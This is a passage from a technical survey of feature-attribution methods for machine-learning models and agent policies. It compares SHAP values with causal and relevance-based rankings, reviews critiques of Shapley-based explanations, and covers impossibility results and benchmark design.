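Bertossi and colleagues also compared the Shapley and causal rankings with one taken from inside the model. They used a public dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, with 23 features for each of about 10,000 applicants. Their classifier sorts the features into ten groups, estimates a risk from each group by logistic regression, and combines the ten risks in a second logistic regression. It rated 1,020 of the 1,975 test applicants as bad risks, and these were the decisions they explained.

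The white-box explanation ranks features using the model's weights. It takes the two feature groups that add most to an applicant's risk and picks up to two features from each. RESP and SHAP use only the model's outputs. Bertossi and colleagues compared the top four features from each method using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

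| Lists compared | Average Jaccard coefficient |
|---|---|
| RESP and white-box | 0.276 |
| SHAP and white-box | 0.213 |
| RESP and SHAP | 0.263 |
| SHAP and Kernel SHAP | 0.44 |
| Two random lists of four | 0.11 |

A coefficient of 0.263 means that RESP and SHAP shared at most about 1.7 of their four features on average, compared with 0.7 for random lists. This overlap is less than a third of the way from chance to a perfect match. In the four agent tasks, the overlap between the causal and Shapley lists was between 70% and 94% of the way.

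Part of the gap arises because RESP found no explanation for 101 applicants when Bertossi and colleagues limited it to changing at most one other feature. But if these applicants were counted as zero overlap, leaving them out would raise the average only to about 0.29. A more important difference is that MeanRESP and the Shapley value average over many combinations of changed features, while RESP stops at the smallest set that works. RESP and SHAP also used different distributions, with independent features for RESP and matching records for SHAP.

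The ranking depends on the version of SHAP. Exact SHAP and Kernel SHAP agreed on two or fewer of the top four features for 58% of applicants (fourth row of the table). Bertossi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to approximation error in Kernel SHAP, which took 0.78 seconds per applicant, compared with 19.8 for exact SHAP. But their exact algorithm computes conditional SHAP, while Kernel SHAP normally estimates marginal SHAP, so the two would probably disagree even with unlimited samples.

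The most striking disagreement in the experiment was over the time since the last credit inquiry, which was RESP's most common top feature but which SHAP never ranked first. Bertossi and colleagues trace this to SHAP's reliance on matching records. Good and bad outcomes were about equally common at each value of this feature, so learning it first barely changes the payoff. Once many other features are known, the only matching record is the applicant's own, so learning it late changes nothing. They conjecture that a richer distribution would remove the problem. But Kernel SHAP rarely ranked the feature first either. If it did use independent draws, matching records can't be the whole explanation.

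The white-box explanation is no better as a reference. It never ranked the external risk estimate first, although that feature was the second most common top feature for RESP and among the most common for SHAP. For one applicant, it ranked two measures of late payment above an external risk estimate of 61. Raising that estimate to 81 would have changed the decision, but no change to either payment measure alone could have. The white-box method uses only the weights attached to the applicant's current values, so it does not account for the much lower weights of other risk estimate values or for how little the weights for the payment measures vary.

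Bertossi and colleagues describe RESP as very close to the white-box explanation. A coefficient of 0.276 doesn't support that, and RESP is almost as close to SHAP as it is to the white-box explanation. Their argument that RESP's explanations are at least as good as the alternatives depends more on cases like this applicant's, where a single change confirms that the feature matters.

### Card fraud and the width of the bins

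The second dataset has 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent, and each has 30 numerical features. A logistic regression flagged 846 of the 28,481 test transactions as fraud. Because almost every value is unique, Bertossi and colleagues grouped each feature's values into bins with equal numbers of transactions.

RESP's most common top features hardly changed between 10 and 500 bins. With SHAP, finer bins spread the top rank more evenly across the features, because fewer records shared any given value. Sundararajan and Najmi worked out the extreme case of this effect, in which every feature gets the same score. Coarser bins would have helped, but SHAP took over 16 hours with 500 bins and did not finish within 24 hours with 100, so the comparison with RESP used 500.

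The average Jaccard coefficient was 0.22, against 0.08 for random lists. According to the paper's appendix, 84% of transactions had one or two shared features in the top four, and 10.5% had none. (The main text gives 85% as sharing at least two, which can't be right, because combined with the appendix's figures it would imply an average coefficient of at least 0.30.) The two methods agreed more on the most important feature. RESP's top feature was among SHAP's top four for 75% of transactions, and SHAP's was among RESP's top four for 67%. A random list of four would include any given feature 13% of the time.

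### Do people prefer the causal explanations?

Neither of the user studies by Nashed and colleagues included SHAP, so they don't show which ranking helps people more when Shapley and causal rankings of the same decision differ. In the highway study described earlier, three of the seven explanations came from older heuristics, one each based on state features, rewards and transition probabilities. The 189 participants preferred the causal explanation of the same type to each heuristic one, and these differences were highly significant.

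The reason may be that the causal explanation is more complete, rather than that it comes from a causal analysis. In the paper's example, the heuristic explanation for a move to the right is only that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation adds that a collision in that lane was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. An explanation built from SHAP's top three features might have contained the same three facts. To separate the effects of completeness and causal analysis, a study would have to show people causal and SHAP explanations of equal length, for decisions where the two methods name different features.

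The second study had 199 participants. Some were told they were passengers, and others that they were drivers who could take control. They rated how each explanation affected their trust and understanding, and whether it was necessary. The two groups' ratings differed clearly only for explanations that referred to likely future states. All the explanations came from the causal method, so the results concern what kind of information people want. A SHAP explanation of the current state's features might have received similar ratings.

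## When do exactly computed SHAP values mislead?

More samples would remove only some of the disagreement between SHAP and the causal rankings, because even an exact SHAP value can be large for a feature that has no bearing on the current decision. Huang and Marques-Silva first reported such cases in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and have since argued that people should stop relying on SHAP in its usual form. Their examples are correct and small enough to check by hand. Whether these examples justify giving up SHAP depends on what the user wants a score to mean.

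### Relevant and irrelevant features

A set of features is sufficient for the current output if fixing them at their current values guarantees that output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. When the braking agent meets a near obstacle at low speed, the low speed alone guarantees that it won't brake. The obstacle is therefore irrelevant, although its SHAP value is +1/8.

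*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) also describes a feature as relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features whose change can alter the output. For a policy with separate inputs, these minimal sets are the actual causes under Halpern's 2015 definition, so an irrelevant feature is not part of any cause.

Their main example has four binary features. The output is 1 when x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. For example, an agent might slow down when an override switch is off and exactly one of three sensors reports an obstacle.

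| x₂, x₃, x₄ | Output if x₁ = 0 | Output if x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four features and the output are now 0. Changing any one of x₂, x₃ or x₄ would change the output to 1, so each is a cause by itself. Changing x₁ would have no effect. When all 16 inputs are equally common, the exact scores are as follows.

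| Feature | Relevant? | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | No | 11/64 ≈ 0.172 |
| x₂, x₃ and x₄, each | Yes | −23/192 ≈ −0.120 |

The irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value. The average output is 3/16, and learning first that x₁ is 0 doubles it to 3/8. Learning x₁ after one or two other features adds 1/4. Learning it last adds nothing, but this is the only case in which the other three features all have their actual values, and it has just a quarter of the weight:

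1/4 × 3/16 + 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 0 = 11/64.

### How often does this happen?

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features in each of the 16 possible states. They emphasise the share of functions that have a problem in at least one state. For most of the problems, the share of all function-state pairs affected is much lower. The table compares scores by absolute value.

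| Problem | Share of functions | Share of states |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Ignoring signs accounts for much of the second row. An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one of the same sign in only about one in nine of those states. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence for their main example, because x₁ neither keeps the output at 0 nor helps to change it. But x₁'s positive score indicates that it did not push the output towards 0, and a ranking by support for the actual output would put it last.

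Most of these functions are arbitrary truth tables that a trained policy is unlikely to resemble, so the percentages don't estimate how often SHAP misleads in practice. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can also score an irrelevant feature higher than a relevant one in Boolean functions with more than four features.

### Scores that depend on distant states

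Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give an even smaller example, in which α can be any number except zero.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 6α |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 2α |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In state (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output, so x₂ is irrelevant. Learning x₁ first raises the expected output by α, and learning x₁ after x₂ lowers the expected output by α, so the SHAP value of x₁ is zero. The SHAP value of x₂ is α. We can make the irrelevant feature's score as large as we like by choosing α, without changing the output in any state where x₁ is 1.

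Exactly computed SHAP values can mislead even when the output has no abrupt jumps. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, construct a continuous function of two features in which the relevant feature scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores 1/2. Even in a linear policy, a relevant feature scores zero when its value equals its mean.

These misleading scores still satisfy the Shapley axioms. In the table above, x₂ affects the output when x₁ is 0, so it is not a null player and the axioms allow it a nonzero score. Relevance concerns which features guarantee the output in this state, whereas SHAP explains how the output differs from its average. Létoffé and colleagues define a misleading score as one that disagrees with relevance, so SHAP fails partly because of the standard they chose.

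The criticism still applies to anyone who reads SHAP values as importance for the current decision. Marques-Silva and Huang quote an influential 2010 paper's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. This holds for marginal SHAP only if the feature has no influence in any state. A score that depends on what the car would do in very different traffic doesn't help a passenger who wants to know what kept the car from braking.

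Relevance has its own weaknesses. A feature counts as relevant even if it matters only in one combination of values that is very rare or impossible. Relevance is also all-or-nothing, so by itself it cannot rank the relevant features.

### Repairing the payoff

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function. A coalition's payoff is 1 if the coalition is sufficient for the current output and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that a feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. No score is negative, and the scores add up to 1. In the four-feature example, a coalition is sufficient only if it contains x₂, x₃ and x₄, so each of them gets 1/3 and x₁ gets 0. The braking agents from earlier sections get the following scores.

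| Situation | SHAP values | Repaired scores |
|---|---|---|
| Near obstacle, high speed; brakes | 3/8, 3/8 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Near obstacle, low speed; does not brake | 1/8, −3/8 | 0, 1 |
| Red light, near obstacle, high speed; would brake for the light alone or the other two together | 5/24, 2/24, 2/24 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

Létoffé and colleagues also prove that the scores stay the same if a coalition instead earns 1 whenever changing its features' values can change the output. This gives a repaired score a causal reading. If we add features one at a time, in random order, to the set allowed to vary, a feature's score is the probability that it is the one that first makes a different output possible.

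The repair discards the size of the effects. When the output is a number, the user has to choose a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same. In the car example, the braking force is the slope plus three times the speed. With a small tolerance, neither feature alone guarantees the force, so each scores 1/2. Each would still score 1/2 if the speed were multiplied by 300 instead of three. For agents with continuous actions, this seems a serious drawback, even though the repair gets the zero scores right.

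A milder repair changes the payoff to the probability that the output stays the same. Létoffé and colleagues tested this on six small decision trees with 112 states in total. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the modified version never did. These trees had more than two classes, and the modification stops the numbers used as class labels from affecting the scores. But when the only possible outputs are 0 and 1, it either leaves the SHAP values unchanged or reverses their signs, so it doesn't help with the four-feature example.

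Computing the repaired scores exactly is also hard. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for a type of Boolean circuit whose ordinary SHAP values can be computed efficiently. Their 2026 paper still lists exact computation as an open research topic. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) proposes related scores that also respect relevance and are easier to compute for some decision trees.

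### nuSHAP in 2025 and 2026

In their 2025 paper, Marques-Silva and colleagues introduce nuSHAP, a program that estimates the repaired scores from random orderings of the features. For complex models, it treats a coalition as sufficient if no input in a sample contradicts this, so the guarantee about irrelevant features holds only relative to that sample. Suppose the sample from the two-feature table lacks the row (0, 1). No remaining row with x₂ = 1 has a different output, so x₂ appears sufficient by itself and gets a score of 1/2.

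Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on eleven datasets and found "essentially no correlation". They measured agreement by rank-biased overlap, which takes the share of features two rankings have in common in their top one, top two and so on, and halves the weight at each step. For four of the datasets, they used an algorithm that goes through every coalition instead of sampling. The table compares nuSHAP with SHAP ranked by absolute value. Its last two columns are calculated for a measure that stops after five features, or four for iris, which has only four.

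| Dataset | Features | Average overlap | Random rankings | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| corral | 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| adult | 14 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.97 |

Agreement is well above chance on all four, so "essentially no correlation" is wrong for them. It does describe the result for images of handwritten digits, where the average overlap was 0.00. But both sets of scores there were estimates, and only about 2,900 images were sampled for 784 pixels.

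Marques-Silva and colleagues were also surprised that the overlap never reached 1 on corral and mux6. The cutoff probably explains this, because it prevents even identical rankings from scoring above 0.97. The highest overlaps they report for iris and corral equal the maximum the cutoff allows.

The 2026 paper repeats the same figures and calls for reassessing the main conclusions of the many publications that build on SHAP. In a July 2026 conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) called rigorous explanation with SHAP a myth. The comparison shows that the two scores often rank features differently, which is expected because they measure different things, but it doesn't support so broad a verdict.

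### Do the axioms fit the user's question?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, question whether a cooperative game is the right model. They point out that the Shapley value is the only way to divide the total that satisfies symmetry, the null-player axiom and linearity (which they call additivity). Dropping any one of the three allows other divisions. Without linearity, for example, we could split the total equally among all features that contribute to at least one coalition.

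Additivity is useful for explaining an average of several networks, because the scores of the average are then the averages of the networks' scores. But a passenger who asks about one action of one policy isn't adding games together, so the question doesn't require additivity. The argument that singles out Shapley's formula nevertheless relies heavily on it.

Averaging over coalitions also makes the scores depend on what counts as a feature. Kumar and colleagues show this for conditional SHAP by adding an exact copy of a feature. Suppose the braking agent's state lists the speed twice, in km/h and in miles per hour. The obstacle now becomes known after the speed in two thirds of the orders instead of half, so its score rises from 3/8 to

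1/3 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 5/12.

Each speed reading gets 1/6, for a total of 1/3, down from 3/8. The obstacle now ranks above the speed, although the agent behaves as before and has no new information.

Many users want to know what a feature contributes given everything else about the current situation. In a Shapley value over n features, that contribution has a weight of only 1/n, or 1/27 for the ant robot.

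Kumar and colleagues conclude that people should avoid Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation. They also cite evidence that someone can design a model to produce misleading SHAP explanations.

### Hidden interactions

We can write any function of the features as a constant, plus a term for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on. Bordt and von Luxburg prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) that Shapley values are linear combinations of the terms in such a decomposition. Each term's value in the current state is divided equally among the features it involves:

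φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

The braking agent's 3/8 was the sum of 1/4 and half of the joint 1/4. A state with n features has up to 2ⁿ terms but only n scores, so different functions can have the same scores.

For example, suppose two independent sensors each read −1 or 1, equally often, and both now read 1. One policy outputs the average of the readings, (x₁ + x₂)/2, and another outputs their product, x₁x₂. Both policies output 1 and have an average output of 0, and each sensor has a SHAP value of 1/2 under either policy. But if one sensor changes to −1, the averaging policy outputs 0 and the product policy outputs −1. If both change, the averaging policy outputs −1 and the product policy still outputs 1.

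The Shapley residual can tell these two policies apart. To calculate it for x₁, we list every step in which a feature joins a coalition, and assign the step the feature's marginal contribution if the feature is x₁ and 0 otherwise. We then fit coalition payoffs by least squares so that their differences match these values as closely as possible. In the best fit, the payoff of the full coalition is the Shapley value of x₁, and the remaining mismatch is its residual. The residual is zero exactly when x₁ contributes the same amount to every coalition.

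For the averaging policy, x₁ always contributes 1/2, so the residual is zero. For the product, x₁ contributes 0 when it joins first and 1 when it joins second. Its SHAP value of 1/2 is the average of these two contributions and differs from each by 1/2. The best-fitting payoffs are 1/4 for x₁ alone, −1/4 for x₂ alone and 1/2 for both, and they leave a residual of size 1/4 at each of the four steps.

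Residuals don't detect every interaction. Let x₁ be the closeness of an obstacle and x₂ the car's speed, independent and both measured from their averages. Two cars have the braking forces

x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ + 5x₁x₂,

and the current state is (0, 1). For either car, the expected force is 0 if neither feature or only the closeness is known, and 1 if the speed or both features are known. The SHAP values are therefore (0, 1) for both cars, and all residuals are zero. If the obstacle comes one unit closer, however, the first car's force rises from 1 to 2 and the second's from 1 to 7. With −5 in place of 5, the force would fall to −3. Because every coalition has the same payoff in both games, no score calculated from the payoffs in this state could distinguish these policies.

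### When the scores lose nothing

The problem disappears if the function has no interaction terms. Such a function is called a generalised additive model:

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ).

Each gᵢ can be any curve, so the model doesn't have to be linear. Under the marginal rule, the SHAP value of feature i is gᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of gᵢ over the background data. If we plot a feature's SHAP values against its own values over many states, we recover gᵢ apart from a constant. Together with the base value, the plotted curves determine the model's output in every state they cover.

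Conversely, if every feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature's own value, the function must be additive, because SHAP values add up to the output minus the base value. So under the marginal rule, if speed is the same in two states but has different SHAP values, the policy contains an interaction that involves speed. This test would reveal the interaction in the second car's policy once we included states with different obstacle distances. It doesn't work for conditional SHAP, whose values can differ in this way just because the features are dependent.

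Bordt and von Luxburg plot the decomposition for four functions. An additive model of credit data has no interactions. Boosted trees for house prices, a nearest-neighbour classifier for travel data and an eight-dimensional checkerboard pattern have them to different degrees. A policy network's design usually doesn't rule out interactions, so we should not assume that its scores are complete.

### What if the feature had a different value?

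A SHAP value does not predict what would happen if a feature changed to a given value, because that value has no special role in the formula. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) makes this point about Shapley values in general, since they give only one number per feature.

Even the direction of a feature's effect can be unclear from its SHAP value. Suppose an agent's acceleration depends only on the gap in the next lane. The acceleration is 3 for a medium gap and 0 for a short or long one, and the three gap lengths are equally common. The average acceleration is then 1, so a medium gap has a SHAP value of 3 − 1 = +2. Changing the medium gap to a short or long one would reduce the acceleration by 3, although the positive SHAP value might suggest that a longer gap would increase it.

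For an additive function, subtracting a feature's SHAP value at the old value from its SHAP value at the new one gives the effect of changing that feature. When features interact, this no longer works. When an obstacle is near, the SHAP value of the braking agent's speed is 3/8 if the speed is high and −3/8 if it is low. The difference is 3/4, but the actual change in the probability of braking is 1. When the obstacle is far away, the two SHAP values are 1/8 and −1/8, a difference of 1/4, but the actual change is zero. Running the policy once at the new speed gives the correct answer in both cases.

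## What does agreement with SHAP establish, and which tests go further?

Since even exact SHAP values can mislead, a method that agrees with them may mislead in the same way. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should stop grading one explanation method by its similarity to another, which they call "agreement as evaluation". They trace the practice to a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace about attention, the weights a language network gives to the words it reads. Jain and Wallace found that these weights correlated only weakly with two simple attribution methods, and concluded that attention is not an explanation. Later papers presented higher correlations as evidence that their own methods were more faithful.

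### Do the established methods agree with one another?

Neely and colleagues tested whether the methods commonly used to check feature attributions agree with one another. They trained two models on each of five collections of English text. One was a BiLSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions, and the other was DistilBERT, a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models). Some tasks involved judging whether a film review was positive, and others involved pairs of sentences, such as judging whether one follows from the other.

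They explained 500 texts per collection with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two fast approximations of SHAP, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on a text with its activity on a reference input. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. The table gives average Kendall correlations between the methods' rankings of all the words in a text. Its first two rows leave out pairs of methods that share an algorithm.

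| Methods compared | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention with the attribution methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Grad-SHAP with Deep-SHAP | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Grad-SHAP with integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Deep-SHAP with DeepLIFT | 0.71 | 0.52 |

Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are supposed to approximate the same quantity, but each agrees much better with the method it is based on than with the other. A new method could therefore pass or fail a comparison with SHAP depending on which software computed the SHAP values. Krishna and colleagues suggest in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that explanation methods may disagree more as models become more complex, which fits the drop in agreement from the BiLSTM to the transformer.

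Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) add two objections in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. First, explanations can look alike even when their rankings are uncorrelated. For one film review, almost all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average correlation between their rankings was 0.01. Second, there may be no single ideal ranking to agree with. If two words contradict each other, it isn't clear which matters more.

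The "technically" example also weakens their main result. If the correlation can be near zero for explanations that look alike, low averages over long texts overstate how much the methods disagree. An agent with eight features has fewer unimportant features whose order can vary. Nashed and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.33 between Shapley and causal rankings on their agents. But the doubt about an ideal ranking applies to agents too, because different versions of SHAP rank the same features differently.

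In 2021, Neely and colleagues recommended diagnostic tests instead of agreement, and accepted rank correlation only where the correct ranking is known. In 2022 they also suggested asking people whether explanations match human intuition for the task. If the aim is faithfulness, this seems less useful than the diagnostic tests because, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026), an expert may reject a correct explanation when the model has found a pattern nobody knew about.

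### How two methods can agree and both be wrong

Two methods that use the same background data share its faults. Too many docked states in a ship's recordings, for instance, would distort both explanations.

Methods can also agree because they change the input in the same way. Suppose an agent's steering is sin(πx), where x is its position in the lane, currently 1. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, can all work by switching features between their current values and zero. The steering is 0 at both values of x, so all three methods give x a score of zero. Yet moving x from 1 to 0.9 changes the steering to 0.31. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) uses functions of this kind to show that methods based on on/off changes can miss how a model works. Background data with other values of x would reveal the dependence, but comparing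 the three methods would not.

Haufe and colleagues describe a problem that better sampling can't fix. A suppressor is a feature that carries no information about the prediction target but helps the model correct another feature, as the breakfast carbohydrates did for blood glucose. In the simplest version, x₁ = y − x₂, and the model computes x₁ + x₂, which equals y. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give x₂ credit, even though it is independent of y.

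The credit given to x₂ accurately describes how the model computes its output, but it wrongly suggests that x₂ is related to y, no matter how many methods agree on it. A common faithfulness test would also miss this mistake, because it checks whether removing a highly scored feature makes the model worse, and removing x₂ does.

### How two methods can disagree and both be right

Han and colleagues show that eight popular methods all do the same thing: they fit a simple model g to the policy f around the current state x. In symbols, each finds the g that minimises

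E[ loss(f, g, x, ξ) ],

where ξ is a random change to the state. The methods differ in the changes they consider and in whether g has to match the policy's outputs or its slopes.

| Method | Changes to the state | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small random noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise of a fixed size | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Random noise of a fixed size | Outputs |
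| Integrated gradients | All features scaled towards zero together | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | The same, but only very slightly | Slopes |
| LIME | Random sets of features switched off | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | The same, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Single features switched off | Outputs |

For the policy x₁³ + 2x₂ in state (1, 1), the gradient is (3, 2), which ranks x₁ first. SHAP with an all-zero baseline gives (1, 2), which ranks x₂ first. Both rankings are correct, but for different changes to the input. Raising x₁ by 0.1 increases the output by 0.33, compared with 0.2 for x₂. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1, compared with 2 for x₂.

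Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood of a state, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least the distance between the policy and the class of simple models. That distance is zero when a linear model explains a linear policy, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any error in that case. For other policies, it guarantees that a poorly fitted neighbourhood exists, but that neighbourhood may not matter in practice.

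In their experiment, the methods that did best depended on how the test disturbed the features. They trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, and explained 100 of its predictions. Then they disturbed the features that each method had ranked lowest, which should barely change the output if the ranking is good. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

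Disagreement with SHAP is therefore evidence against another method only if both are meant to predict the effects of the same changes. If a passenger wants to know what a slightly higher speed would do, the gradient may be a better guide than SHAP where the two disagree.

### What the comparison is good for

The best reason to check against SHAP is that it catches mistakes in code. On a linear policy, marginal SHAP must equal each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, and so must the gradient multiplied by that distance. If a new method should also reduce to this formula, a mismatch reveals an error in the program or in the derivation. The check would expose swapped feature names, a reversed sign or scores for the wrong action. Passing it is only weak evidence of how the method behaves on other policies, but the check takes very little effort.

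Comparison with SHAP is also the right test for a fast method meant to approximate it. Beechey and Şimşek designed their networks to do this because earlier fast approximations were built for single predictions rather than for an agent that keeps learning. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a network that estimates SHAP values from a table of inputs and predictions, without running the model that made the predictions. It is trained on synthetic datasets generated from random causal graphs. The training targets are Shapley values, computed exactly when there are few features and estimated from random orderings otherwise. For methods like these, agreement with SHAP is accuracy by definition, but an accurate approximation also reproduces any errors in SHAP.

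### What a set of scores can't reveal

In the earlier example, the agent accelerated most at a medium gap, so the gap's positive SHAP value did not mean that a longer gap would increase acceleration. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a far more general result.

Suppose a policy has one feature, whose current value is 0. In the background data, the feature is −1 half the time and 1 half the time, so its SHAP value is f(0) minus the average of f(−1) and f(1). If two policies both output 0 at 0 and −1 at both background values, each has a SHAP value of +1. But close to 0, one policy's output can rise with the feature while the other's falls, because the calculation uses only those three points.

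The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and has to decide which of two responses, g₀ or g₁, the policy shows when one feature moves by up to δ in either direction. The two responses can be any pair, such as "rises" and "falls", or "changes" and "stays constant". The theorem has four conditions.

- The scores add up to the output minus its background average.
- When the policy is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
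- The background data include values of the feature outside the range of width δ on either side, but not only extremely distant ones.
- The policy could be any function that follows g₀ or g₁ within that range and is piecewise linear outside it.

Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions. Conditional SHAP violates the second when features are dependent, as in the copied-feature example, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it. Networks of moderate size meet the last condition.

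Let sensitivity be the chance of choosing g₁ when it is true, and specificity the chance of choosing g₀ when it is true, each for the policy where the user does worst. Under the four conditions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. The proof works like the example above. For any score and any local response, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a policy with that score and that response.

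This is a worst-case result, so SHAP can still be right about some policies. For example, a user who knows that the policy is linear can recover its coefficients from the scores. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that errors can be common even in a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, with a background average of xⁿ between 1/2 and 1, the score and the slope have different signs between 25% and 50% of the time.

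They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 inputs per dataset, they used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. They determined the correct answers by moving the feature by up to 10% of its range and rerunning the network. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

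SHAP did poorly on the first task partly because Bilodeau and colleagues took a high score to mean that raising the feature raises the output. For a linear model, this rule fails whenever the feature is below its mean, even though the scores contain the right answer. They chose the rule because researchers use SHAP this way, so the result is a fair warning about that practice. The theorem also covers every other rule for reading the scores.

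*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly concludes that a single explanation of one decision reveals nothing tangible about a complex model unless someone also guarantees that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. This matters for audits because the audited company may be the only one able to give such a guarantee.

Bilodeau and colleagues' own proposal is to skip the scores and run the model. To find out whether the output responds to a feature, draw n random values within the range of interest and check whether any of them changes the output. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, the test detects a change of at least ε with probability

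1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and never reports a dependence that doesn't exist. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. For ten features that may change together, Bilodeau and colleagues put the cost at roughly 20,000 runs, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features. That is still slightly fewer than the 25,600 runs needed for the swimming robot's exact SHAP values. The test does need a known limit on how fast the output changes, which a policy that jumps from "brake" to "don't brake" doesn't have. Its action probabilities may have one.

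### Tests with known answers

A researcher can also know what a policy depends on by writing it by hand. The policy can ignore one feature, use another in every state and use a third only in combination, and the researcher can then check whether an attribution method's results reflect this. Methods can fail even to identify an input that has no effect. Neely and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which LIME and SHAP tended to rank a word that contributed nothing as the most relevant.

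Han and colleagues ran a milder version of the handwritten test on a linear model of life expectancy, whose weights they could read directly. The gradient and SmoothGrad returned the weights. Kernel SHAP, LIME, occlusion and integrated gradients returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value, which Han and colleagues count as a failure to recover the model. That seems too strict, because the weight times the value is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to zero. Even with full knowledge of a policy, we can't judge which scores are right without stating what they should predict.

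Handwritten policies may also be unlike trained ones. Many benchmarks therefore generate data from a known formula and train a network on them. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) does this with datasets in which most of the features are pure noise, and compares several methods on the same trained network. In its linear task, 15 of 20 features are noise, and the correct score of each remaining feature is proportional to the size of

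weight × (value − mean).

This is the formula for marginal SHAP, so the answer key favours SHAP, although SHAP still didn't match it perfectly. In the tasks with nonlinear formulas, the key is the slope of the true formula times the input, which favours methods that multiply gradients by inputs, including the paper's own. A benchmark with known answers can therefore be biased towards one method, just as a comparison with SHAP is.

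*XAI-Units* (2025) points out that the reference answers describe the formula that generated the data, but a trained network may have learned something else. The test could then penalise an attribution for correctly showing that the network relies on a noise feature. *XAI-Units* avoids this by pairing synthetic data with handcrafted models whose behaviour is known.

The gap between formula and network is widest when features are strongly correlated, because equally accurate networks can then rely on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once in this situation. If one network relies more on the radar and an equally good one relies more on the camera, a single ranking for both must either be wrong about one of them or leave the two sensors unranked. Retraining an agent can therefore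 change the correct ranking as well as the estimated one.

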